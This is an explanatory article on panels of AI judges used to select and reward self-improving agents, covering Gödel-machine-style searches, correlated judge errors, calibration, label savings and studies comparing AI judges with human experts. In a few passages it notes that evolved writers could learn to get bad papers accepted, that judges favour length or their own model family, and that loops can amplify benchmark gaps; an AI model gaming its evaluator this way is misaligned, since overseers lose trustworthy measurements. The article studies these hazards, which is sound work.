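# Panels of AI judges as a selection and reward signal for self-improving AI systems

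## Judges, panels and agents that rewrite themselves

A self-improving agent is a program that contains a large language model and edits its own source code to do some task better. The edits change the code around the model, which sets its instructions, the tools it can call, and the order in which it drafts, checks and revises. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually stay the same. A search procedure produces many edited versions, scores each one on sample tasks, and develops the better ones further.

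Such a search needs scores faster than people can produce them. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, gave each of their main searches a budget of 12,288 evaluations, each of which is one attempt by one version of an agent at one task. A computer can run tests on the result of a programming task, but no test suite exists for a scientific paper. If half of the evaluations were fresh drafts of papers and a human referee spent two hours on each, a single search would need about 12,000 hours of refereeing, or roughly six years of one person's working time. Developers therefore use a judge, meaning any AI system that scores another system's work. A judge of papers or code is usually called a reviewer, and a judge of proofs is called a grader. Several judges that score the same work and pool their verdicts form a panel.

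The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) is a search that improves agents and their judges together. During the search, one frozen reviewer at a time accepts or rejects the writers' drafts. A panel of four reviewers compares the finished writers afterwards and plays no part in selecting them. Similarly, for proofs, one frozen grader guides the search and three graders evaluate the finished provers. Iacob and colleagues report that the panel accepted papers from RQGM's writers 1.78 to 1.86 times as often as papers from a search with fixed judges.

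### How the loop works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that the later systems extend. Its agent writes software and improves as follows.

1. An archive opens with a single, deliberately plain agent: a language model with one tool for shell commands and another for viewing and editing files.
2. The search picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's odds and a large number of existing children lowers them, but no agent's odds fall to zero.
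3. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature, and writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child takes the tests: ten tasks to begin with, fifty more if it shows that it can still edit code, and up to 200 in all if it ranks among the best.
5. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. The search then picks another parent.

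The paper writer "takes the tests" by sending drafts to a reviewer, and its score is the acceptance rate, the share of drafts the reviewer accepts. The edits can be small. In Iacob and colleagues' paper-writing search, the line that led to the best writer gained a longer word target, a rule for resuming a draft exactly where it broke off, and rules that keep claims within the evidence.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results support keeping weak children in the archive. Twice on the way to its best agent, at rounds 4 and 56, a child scored worse than its parent, but later descendants of that child outscored every earlier agent. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench (repairs to real software repositories), up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it went from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran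 one variant without an archive, so that each agent could only edit the latest version, and another with an editor that never improved. Both did worse than the full search. One feature that the full search added, without anyone specifying it, was a routine that makes several attempts at a task and then uses another model call to judge which is best.

### From proof to measured benefit

The original idea, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, was much stricter. *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical program that searches for formal proofs about itself and rewrites its code only once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Schmidhuber showed that such rewrites are globally optimal, within the limits that Gödel's theorems place on provability. An agent that contains a language model cannot realistically meet this requirement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out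 that a tool for running tests sounds like an improvement but may confuse a model whose training did not prepare it for that tool, and no proof can settle the matter in advance. Their machine measures the benefit of a change instead, so a gain is shown only for what the tests measure, and some of it may be luck.

A survey of the field, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), traces several descendants of Schmidhuber's idea. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changed the choice of parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, observed that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their search therefore pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

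clade score = successes in the clade ÷ (successes + failures in the clade)

In a made-up example, a reviewer accepts 6 of 10 drafts by writer A, and 5 and 4 of 10 by A's two children. Writer B gets 4 of 10, but its children get 7 and 8. A search that ranks agents by their own scores would choose A. The clade scores, which pool each writer's results with its children's, are 15/30, or 0.50, for A and 19/30, or 0.63, for B, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to choose B. It draws a random value for each agent from a distribution around its clade score and expands the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when there is less evidence. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the guidance measures of two earlier systems had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with long-run improvement. The clade score's correlation was 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked part of SWE-bench,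 and 0.63 on Polyglot.

The same search also separates making new agents from testing old ones. It creates a new version only when N^α, with N the number of evaluations so far and α a constant between 0 and 1, is at least as large as the number of versions in the archive. With 12,288 evaluations and α = 0.6, the setting in most of the RQGM runs, that allows about 280 versions. At the end, the search returns the agent with the best pessimistic estimate, for instance the 5th percentile of the distribution for its true success rate. A writer with 3 acceptances out of 3 gets about 0.47, while one with 60 out of 80 gets about 0.66 and would be chosen. This guards against lucky results but not against reviewer bias, since a reviewer that favors long papers will keep favoring them however many evaluations are run.

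Wang and colleagues prove that a search with perfect knowledge of a clade's long-run potential could reproduce the Gödel Machine's decisions, but they also assume that a given agent's chance of passing a given task never changes. Software tests meet this condition fairly well, but a judge that improves during the search violates it. The RQGM therefore freezes its judges within each period, called an epoch, and changes them only between epochs.

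*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes a different restriction, the reliance on coding tasks. An agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing its own code, but an agent that gets better at writing papers doesn't necessarily. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a fixed, hand-made step to turn test logs into instructions for the next edit. A hyperagent combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the edits in one program, and the editing agent can rewrite both. In principle this works for any task that a computer can perform.

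One of the tasks in *Hyperagents* was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. The best agents reached a median accuracy of 71% over five runs, with an interval from 59% to 75%, compared with 63% for a fixed reviewer from earlier work. The first agent scored zero, mostly because it gave its answers in a format that the scoring program could not read. A search can check a reviewing agent's verdicts against the conference's decisions, but there is no such decision for a paper that an agent has just written.

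### Single calls, agent judges and panels

A judge can be a single call to a language model. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026, November revision) represents this case as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work under judgment, C is accompanying material such as a scoring guide, and ŷ is the verdict. The judge can use only x, C and the model's own memory.

An agent judge gathers evidence before it decides. At step t it holds a state s_t, which summarises its findings so far. It chooses an action a_t, such as opening a file, and receives an observation o_t, which it adds to the state. After the last step T, it forms its verdict ŷ = g(s_T) from everything it has collected. The order of the steps may follow a fixed script or depend on what the judge finds. You et al. require at least one step to obtain evidence, verify something specific, or reconsider a judgment in the light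 of another check. Adding more calls, new role names and a final vote does not meet this requirement.

Suppose a draft paper claims that a new method cuts errors by a third. A single-call reviewer can assess whether the claim sounds plausible and whether the text supports it. Calling the same reviewer twenty times and taking the majority verdict evens out the variation between calls, but all twenty calls read the same text. If the experiment's code would give a different number, none of the calls can detect this, while an agent reviewer can run the code. Telling the twenty calls to act as different characters, such as a strict professor or a kind editor, changes little as long as each one still gives an overall score from the same text. A team in which one member checks the statistics and another looks up the citations does meet the condition.

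A panel's members can be single-call judges or agent judges. The January version of the survey distinguished less strictly between the two. In that version, You and colleagues sorted agent judges by autonomy. Procedural judges follow a fixed sequence, reactive judges choose their next check based on what they have found, and self-evolving judges revise their own criteria while they work. A co-evolved judge, which a search improves alongside the agents it scores, need not be any of these. Its code changes between versions, but a given version may still deliver its verdict in one call.

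That seems to be the case for the paper reviewers in the RQGM, although Iacob and colleagues describe their panel as agents-as-judges. Their paper reviewer began as one model call, and the changes they quote from its development concern the wording of its acceptance standard. Under the November definition, it looks like a single-call judge with better instructions. Their later code reviewers fit the term "agents-as-judges" better, because they read files in the software repository before they decide, and the last of them applies the proposed patch to a scratch copy.

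### Selecting, training and measuring

A verdict on a paper can be used in different ways, and the same error causes different problems in each. As a selection signal, the verdict helps decide which version of the writer the search keeps or develops, while the model's weights stay the same. If the reviewer overrates fluent prose, the search will derive more new versions from those that write fluently.

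When a judge's verdict serves as a reward, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly scored text more likely. You et al. list this kind of training, usually called reinforcement learning, among the main uses of AI judges, along with filtering synthetic training data. Training on the verdicts also builds the judge's preference for fluent text into the weights, where it affects the model's output on other tasks.

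A judge can also evaluate the finished writer after the search ends. Its mistakes then distort people's view of the writer without having shaped the writer itself, but only if the judge is independent of the search. Of the four reviewers on the RQGM's panel, one came from the RQGM's own search and another from the comparison search.

An experiment in the same work with a simulated four-legged robot keeps the three functions separate and uses no AI judge. An agent writes a reward function, and a training algorithm uses it to teach the robot to walk. A fixed measure of walking that the agent cannot edit, rather than the agent's own reward, determines which versions of the agent the search favours. The final measurement is how high the robot jumps when the selected agent writes a reward for jumping, a task not used in the search. With papers, the same kind of reviewer tends to do all the grading,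 so the experiment has to be designed to keep the functions separate.

### What counts as ground truth

Ground truth is the outside standard that a judge stands in for. For code, it is usually a set of executable tests, the firmest standard in use here. Tests still cover only the behaviour that their writers thought to check. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits properties such as safety or robustness, a self-improving loop could amplify the omission over generations. They add that SWE-bench is probably in the training data of language models because it is so widely used. A pass-or-fail verdict is also coarse. To train and check code reviewers, Iacob and colleagues collected failing patches for DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and selected the most nearly correct ones, which passed 91% of the tests on average.

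For proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, the standard is an expert's grade. IMO-GradingBench contains solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, each graded by a human out of 7. In the RQGM, a proof passes only if the grader awards all 7 points. The experts grade with guidelines and reference solutions, which makes a correct proof harder to score when it takes an unexpected approach. The RQGM's grader had this problem, and a later edit, made to bring its grades closer to the human ones, led it to give credit to proofs that differ from the reference.

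The standard for judging papers is the weakest. The RQGM takes its labels from APReS, a collection of machine-learning papers with the accept or reject decisions of real conferences. These decisions depend partly on the referees' priorities, and acceptance does not establish that a paper's results are correct or important. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who use the same source, treat paper review as having no objective ground truth and claim only to test whether an agent can reproduce human decisions.

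The RQGM uses fixed sets of such labelled examples as anchors to test its judges. Iacob and colleagues concede that both the paper decisions and the proof grades are imperfect, and that a weak or biased anchor would let the judges drift. The paper anchor also holds papers with conference decisions, while the paper writer produces new ones that no human referee has seen, so a reviewer can agree with every decision in the anchor and still misjudge the writer's drafts.

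## Theory: what a panel adds to one judge, and how many human labels it can save

The mathematical case for panels goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a question has one right and one wrong answer, that each judge has the same probability p of getting it right, and that the judges err independently, so that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. As the jury grows, the accuracy of its majority vote rises toward 100% if p is above one half and falls if p is below one half.

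Take three reviewers who are each right about 70% of papers. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time with three reviewers, 83.7% with five and 90.1% with nine. If each reviewer were right only 40% of the time, a majority of three would be right 35.2% of the time.

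The gain depends on the reviewers making independent errors. Suppose instead that a fifth of the papers contain a flaw that no reviewer can spot, and that on the other papers each reviewer is right 87.5% of the time. Each reviewer is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority of three now reaches only 76.6%, nine reviewers reach 79.8%, and no panel can exceed 80%, because adding reviewers doesn't help with flaws that none of them can spot.

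### How many independent judges a panel is worth

A formula from survey statistics puts a number on this loss. Let each of n judges give a score whose error has variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. At r = 0 their errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 they are identical. The error in the panel's average score has variance

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The average of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

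m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Four judges with r = 0.5 are worth 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 no panel of any size is worth more than two independent judges.

| Judges on the panel | Worth at r = 0.2 | Worth at r = 0.39 | Worth at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

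Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same base architecture. Even after controlling for these factors, the researchers found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided. Upgrading every member of a panel may therefore improve each judge while reducing what each one adds to the rest.

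Kohli (2026) measured r directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. The mean correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas the majority of simulated independent judges with the same error rates, matched for difficulty, was right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time instead of the predicted 0.02%, but they were still much more reliable than split verdicts, which were wrong 37% of the time.

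The best single judge in that experiment scored 71.8%, about the same as the panel, and on three further tasks the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Removing one of the nine models raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped, and no stable pooling method that Kohli tried closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Asking the models to reason step by step made matters slightly worse, raising r to 0.46.

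Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, since many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous and the "right" answer is only the one the majority chose. Ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, though, because the panel was worth just 2.0 judges on a task with fixed answers. Kohli cautions that the correlation could differ for open-ended work or code review, and nothing in the study resembles refereeing a whole paper. The nine models also date from 2024 and 2025.

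### What mixed panels gain

Mixing models from different companies is the usual remedy. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed it when most developers used GPT-4 as their only judge. The panel pooled the votes of three smaller models: Command R from Cohere, Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders was 0.763 and GPT-4's was 0.627, as measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run.

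Much of that advantage came from GPT-4 judging poorly with the prompt it had. When the researchers told it not to overthink, its kappa rose to 0.725. The panel's kappa was only slightly higher than its best member's on two sets of questions (0.763 against 0.749, and 0.906 against 0.902), and on a third it was slightly lower than Haiku's (0.867 against 0.873). The panel did reduce the effect of individual judges' biases. The differences between its scores for various models and the human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. In one of the tests, each model that also served as a judge had its score inflated most when it judged itself, and pooling dilutes that kind of favouritism.

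A newer panel goes further and excludes all judges from the writer's own model family. Masoero (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, evaluated an agent that drafts replies to support tickets for a software service. Three judges from three other model families checked 1,121 factual claims in the agent's replies against human engineers' answers. The majority found 245 claims correct and 57 incorrect. Most of the rest could not be checked because the engineers' short replies did not cover them. Masoero also separately ran a fourth judge from the agent's own family. It marked 279 claims correct and 164 incorrect, so it found the agent right in 63% of the claims it could check, compared with 81% for the panel. It also rated the agent's reply as more useful than the engineer's less often than the panel did. Sharing a model family with the agent can evidently make a judge harsher, though one test of one agent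 can't show how often this happens.

The judges agreed well with each other about the claims, with a kappa of 0.73 (in a version for more than two raters). But when Masoero relabelled a sample of 51 claims without seeing the verdicts, the agreement between human and panel was only about 0.30. This is a weak check, with one annotator and few claims, but errors shared by the judges would produce such a gap. The judges also preferred the agent's reply in every case where it was more than twice as long as the engineer's. Longer replies may well contain more useful material, but if this preference was a bias towards length, three model families shared it.

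Other methods change how the panel's votes are used. *RoPoLL* (Acharya and Pan, 2026) studies panels in which some judges fail in a consistent direction, for instance by giving everything the same grade. Averaging is the best way to pool scores with ordinary random noise, but it passes a failed judge's bias on to the result, and enlarging the panel doesn't help if the share of failed judges stays the same. If three reviewers give a paper 5, 5 and 6 out of 10 and a broken one always gives 10, the mean is 6.5 and the median 5.5. *RoPoLL* therefore replaces the average with an estimator that resists outliers, which reduced error by about 19% in one of its comparisons. This protects against a faulty minority, but when most of the panel makes the same mistake, the judge who is right becomes the outlier. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses that case by estimating when a panel's judges are likely to miss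 the same false claims and checking the panel's riskier acceptances against outside evidence.

### From an acceptance rate to the share of good work

Even a judge with no noise at all would not make the acceptance rate equal to the share of good papers. Let θ be the true share of good papers, t the fraction of good papers that the reviewer accepts, and f the fraction of bad papers that it accepts. The observed acceptance rate A is then

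A = tθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (A − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of good papers and 30% of bad ones, and 20% of a writer's papers are good. The acceptance rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.40, twice the true share of good papers. The correction recovers the true share: (0.40 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20.

False accepts also distort comparisons between writers. If a second writer produces good papers 40% of the time, twice as often as the first, the same reviewer accepts 50% of its work, which is only 1.25 times the first writer's acceptance rate. A third writer produces good papers 20% of the time, like the first, but its bad papers are so fluent that the reviewer accepts half of them. Its acceptance rate is 56%, 1.4 times the first writer's, although it produces no more good papers. The ratios of 1.78 to 1.86 for the RQGM's writers also compare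 acceptance rates. They would understate the real improvement if the panel's error rates were the same for both groups of papers, and they could overstate it if the RQGM's writers had learned to get more bad papers accepted.

The correction is only as accurate as the values of t and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration set, a sample of works that both humans and the judge have scored. Small errors in these estimates matter because the formula divides by t − f. If the calibration set suggested that the reviewer accepts 25% of bad papers when the real figure is 30%, the first writer's estimate would rise from 20% to 27%. Using one writer's calibration for another can cause a larger error. Applying the first writer's values to the third writer gives (0.56 − 0.30)/0.50, or 52% good papers, when the true figure is 20%.

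For this reason *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks researchers to justify any calibration shared between models, and warns that when two models are nearly tied, a modest leftover bias can reverse their apparent order. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend a separate calibration for each pair of judge and model, having found that a judge's errors depend on which model it is judging. A model used as the answer key overrates weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself, and underrates stronger ones, because it rejects correct answers it would have missed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimation and lets them vary between groups of outputs. A reviewer that is reliable on short papers and unreliable on long ones would then get a different correction for each.

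### How many labels a judge can save

This work is needed even when a judge usually agrees with human labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with the ground truth 85% of the time can still overstate or understate a system's score by up to 15 points, because its errors may all go in one direction. If it overrates one system and underrates another, it can rank them in the wrong order even when their true scores are almost 30 points apart.

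A few human labels can remove the bias. Imagine that a reviewer accepts 40% of 2,000 drafts, and that human referees read 100 further drafts by the same writer. The reviewer accepts 42 of those, and the humans consider 22 good. The reviewer is therefore about 20 points too generous to this writer, and the corrected estimate is 40% − 20 points = 20%. With N judged drafts and n drafts that both have scored, the general form is

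estimate = (mean verdict on the N drafts) + (mean of label − verdict on the n drafts)

The 2,000 cheap verdicts leave almost no random error in the first term, so the uncertainty comes mostly from the second. If the reviewer's verdicts track the human labels closely, the differences vary little and a small n is enough. If they don't, the reviewer helps very little, and a refined version of the formula gives its verdicts less weight. Dorner and colleagues prove that this refined version is essentially the best available. In their setting, using the judge is equivalent to multiplying the number of human labels by at most

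1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the ground truth. At ρ = 0.6 the factor is 1.56, so 256 labels with the judge's help do the work of 400 without it.

Their main theorem shows that a judge no better than the system it judges can save at most half the labels, however many verdicts it gives. The theorem assumes that the verdicts and the ground truth are both yes or no, the labelled works are a random sample, and the estimate is unbiased. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the ground truth at least half the time, but no more often than the system's work is good. Under these conditions ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the factor cannot exceed two.

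This last condition comes from question answering, where it means that the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. The limit also applies when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the system fails, because swapping "good" and "bad" leaves the mathematics unchanged. This second case covers the reviewer in the running example, which agrees with the truth 72% of the time. That is well above the writer's 20% success rate but below its 80% failure rate, so rejecting every paper would be right more often than the reviewer is. The reviewer's ρ² is 0.17 and its factor is 1.2, which means that 100 labels used with the reviewer are as useful as 120 without it.

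The limit is higher when judging a task is easier than doing it. In a more general version of the result, it rises from two to four for a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it judges. Dorner and colleagues suggest that larger savings are possible on tasks whose results are much easier to check than to produce, which might include grading proofs, and on tasks with enough labelled data to train a specialised judge. In their experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, the factor for yes-or-no verdicts exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and it was often well below two. The exact limit also need not hold under more sophisticated sampling, such as drawing separately from easy and hard questions, but in their tests this rarely raised the factor above two either.

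The same mathematics applies to a panel's pooled verdict as to a single judge's. The panel saves more labels only if its verdict correlates better with the ground truth, and correlated errors among its judges keep that improvement small. A search also needs many more labels than a single evaluation, because a judge's bias can differ between writers and each writer therefore needs its own labels. Labeling a hundred papers for each of 280 versions would take 28,000 labels, or 14,000 with a judge at the theorem's limit. The RQGM's fixed anchor avoids this labeling but does not measure the bias for each writer.

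### Why the top scorer looks better than it is

A search can pick a good version without scoring every version exactly, but picking the highest score introduces its own error. Suppose 280 writers are equally good, and a reviewer accepts 40% of each one's drafts in the long run. If each writer submits ten drafts, there is a 97% chance that at least one has eight or more accepted. The search would then choose a writer with an apparent acceptance rate of at least 80%, an overestimate that statisticians call the winner's curse. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces this effect by using a pessimistic estimate for its final choice, but eight acceptances out of ten still give an estimate of about 53%.

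*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the size of the error. A search proposes K changes, measures each one's gain and takes the best. If the tests are fresh, the measured gain exceeds the true gain on average by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for K = 10. If σ is 10 points and h² is one quarter, the best of ten changes looks about 15.4 points better than the average change, but 11.5 of those points are noise and 3.9 are real.

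Comparing a single change with the current version produces the same bias if the search keeps only the changes that appear to help. If a change makes a writer 5 points worse and the measurement has a standard deviation of 5 points, the measurement is right on average but still shows an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured improvement averages 2.6 points. When most proposed edits are harmful, a large share of the accepted ones can be harmful edits that were measured as improvements.

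A judge's overall agreement with human ratings is a poor guide to how well it picks the best of several responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge picked the best of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, but its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help a judge choose among responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge's coarse scale left 67% of pairs tied. When the judge compared two responses side by side instead of scoring each separately, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement. Similarly, testing a reviewer on an anchor of very different papers could overstate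 how well it will do in a search, where it must distinguish between similar versions of one writer.

Averaging the scores of more judges reduces the winner's curse, but only up to a point. Suppose each reviewer's score for a writer contains random error that differs between reviewers, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and error that all reviewers share, such as a liking for that writer's confident tone, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Among ten equally good writers, the top scorer would on average look 15.4 points better than they are with one reviewer, 11.1 points with four, 9.3 points with a hundred and 9.2 points with an unlimited panel.

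Score corrections have a similar limit. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of the winner's curse on language model leaderboards, found that a statistical correction makes the scores less inflated, but that nearly tied models remain hard to rank. Retesting the winner on new drafts would remove the part of its lead that came from lucky drafts, but only a comparison with ground truth can show how much of the remaining lead comes from the reviewers' shared tastes.

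## Agreement studies: agent judges compared with human experts

A judge's error rates come from studies in which people and the judge score the same work. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao et al., October 2024), the study that gave agent judges their name, used the work of three coding agents (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, all running on GPT-4o) on 55 small AI-development tasks. One task was to write a script that hides the word "FUTURE" in images, makes the images 1080p and saves them in a given folder. The tasks contain 365 such requirements, so judging all three agents took 1,095 verdicts. Three experts first judged every requirement separately. This took 58 hours, and any two of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. They then debated for another 28.5 hours until they agreed, and their consensus became the ground truth.

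Averaged over the three coding agents, the agent judge matched the consensus on 88% of requirements, compared with 70% for a single-call judge, 87% for one human expert and 94% for a majority vote of the three humans. The single-call judge did only slightly better than a judge that always answered "not met", which would have been right about 63% of the time because the coding agents met only about 37% of the requirements.

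Most of the agent judge's advantage came from finding the right evidence. On OpenHands's projects, a version that only asked the model for a verdict matched the consensus 65% of the time. Adding a map of the project's files raised this to 76%, reading the files raised it to 82%, and locating the file relevant to each requirement raised it to 90%. A memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one wrong verdict led to others. The whole evaluation took the agent judge two hours and cost about $31, while the humans took 86.5 hours, which would cost about $1,300 at $15 an hour.

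The comparison is biased in both directions. It favors the humans because each of them helped write the consensus they were measured against. The researchers also chose the judge's components by how well they worked on these same tasks, which favors the judge. Even a judge with a high overall match rate can be wrong about the projects that a search would keep. The experts found that one of GPT-Pilot's 55 projects met every requirement, but the agent judge passed three, so at least two of those passes were wrong.

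### Two studies from 2026 with different results

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. Its benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks that require an agent to build a financial model from scratch. The hardest would take an experienced modeler about 33 hours. The judge is an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It receives the finished workbook, a correct solution and a list of yes-or-no criteria. There are 109 criteria in all, but not every one applies to every task. One requires negative numbers to appear in parentheses, and another requires a single labeled date to drive all the time periods in the model.

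To test the judge, the researchers first prepared two workbooks for each criterion, one that clearly met it and one with a planted violation. The judge was right in 98.2% of 654 verdicts. Finance experts then graded 12 workbooks that four agents had built, and the judge agreed with them on 96.4% of 1,152 determinations. It wrongly flagged 1.8% of the criteria that a workbook met and missed 11.1% of the violations.

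The 1,152 determinations come from 12 workbooks, about 96 from each. An agent's unusual sheet layout can cause many related errors, so the effective sample size is smaller than 1,152. The experts also belonged to the four-person team of finance specialists that created the benchmark, and people who help write criteria are likely to interpret them similarly.

Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, found much weaker judges. They gave coding agents eight published datasets of mouse brain recordings, with the original papers and code. The agents had to convert the recordings into a common format for training a program that predicts behavior from neural activity. This involves many small scientific decisions, such as which trials to leave out and how finely to divide time. Two people independently rated 1,236 of these decisions against solutions the researchers had written by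 hand. The AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each judged the decisions once with only the published materials and once with the handwritten solutions as well.

The table compares the other raters with the first human, who found 159 mistakes among the 1,236 decisions. The last column gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of mistakes a rater caught and the share of sound decisions it accepted. The last row shows a hypothetical rater that accepts every decision.

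| Rater | Mistakes caught (of 159) | False alarms (of 1,077) | Raw agreement | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 95 | 59 | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Code, no reference | 45 | 87 | 83.7% | 60.1% |
| Codex, no reference | 89 | 234 | 75.4% | 67.1% |
| Claude Code, with reference | 114 | 219 | 78.6% | 75.7% |
| Codex, with reference | 137 | 332 | 71.4% | 76.7% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 87.1% | 50.0% |

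Raw agreement is misleading here. Claude Code without a reference has the highest raw agreement of the four AI judges, even though it missed 114 of the 159 mistakes, and a judge that approved everything would score higher than all four. The spreadsheet judge's raw agreement should be read with the same caution, because its error rates imply that the workbooks violated about 19% of the criteria. A judge that found no violations would therefore have matched the experts about 81% of the time. On balanced accuracy, which corrects for this imbalance, the spreadsheet judge scores 93.5%, still far above the neuroscience judges, which score 76% to 77% with a reference and 60% to 67% without one.

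### What separates the two cases

The reference solution is part of the explanation. In the neuroscience study, the same judges made the same decisions with and without it, which isolates its effect. Claude Code caught 28% of the mistakes without the solution and 72% with it. The spreadsheet judge always had a correct solution to work from, but a reviewer of newly written papers does not, because no known correct solution exists yet.

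A reference doesn't explain the whole gap, because the neuroscience judges remained much weaker even with one. MBABench-2.0 also gave every agent house standards that settled matters of taste, such as how to show negative numbers, so the judge only had to check whether a workbook followed a known rule. The neuroscience decisions, by contrast, often had several defensible answers, and judges with a reference tended to treat harmless departures from it as mistakes. Codex raised 332 false alarms with the reference and 234 without it.

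People found those decisions hard too. Measured against the first human, the second human's balanced accuracy was 77.1%, about the same as the judges with a reference, but the judges still aren't as good as a person. The first human agreed with 62% of the second human's 154 flags, but with only 29% of the 469 flags from Codex with a reference. A search that used Codex as a judge would discard almost a third of the sound decisions.

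Even very small error rates matter when a work must pass many checks. Suppose that a workbook is perfect and that the spreadsheet judge wrongly flags 1.82% of criteria, independently of one another. The chance that it passes all 109 is

0.9818¹⁰⁹ ≈ 0.14

Poeltl and colleagues therefore let a workbook pass with a few flagged criteria, from one to three at each of four levels of importance, as long as the final calculations are correct. They estimate that a perfect workbook passes 94.6% of the time under this rule, which also lets through some workbooks with real faults.

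### When judges agree with each other

AI judges can agree with each other more than they agree with human experts, so a developer without human grades can't safely treat agreement within a panel as a sign that its verdicts are sound. In the neuroscience study, with the reference solution, the ratings of Claude Code and Codex had a correlation of 0.73 with each other but only about 0.50 with the human ratings. The two humans' ratings had a correlation of 0.61. Comparing only the agreement within each pair would have made the AI judges look more reliable than the humans.

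When Zhang and Branson ran one judge twice, its results correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8 across runs, and the two judges agreed with each other about as closely. A second judge from another company therefore added little more independent opinion than a repeat run of the first. Having one company's agent judge the other's work did not improve accuracy either.

Zhang and Branson also tried a panel of two that reports a mistake only when both judges do. It caught 107 mistakes and raised 191 false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 74.8%, slightly below either judge alone. If the judges' false alarms had been independent, both would have flagged about 68 sound decisions instead of 191. Some of these shared alarms could be real mistakes that the first human missed, but the pattern fits the correlated errors that other studies have measured on simpler tasks.

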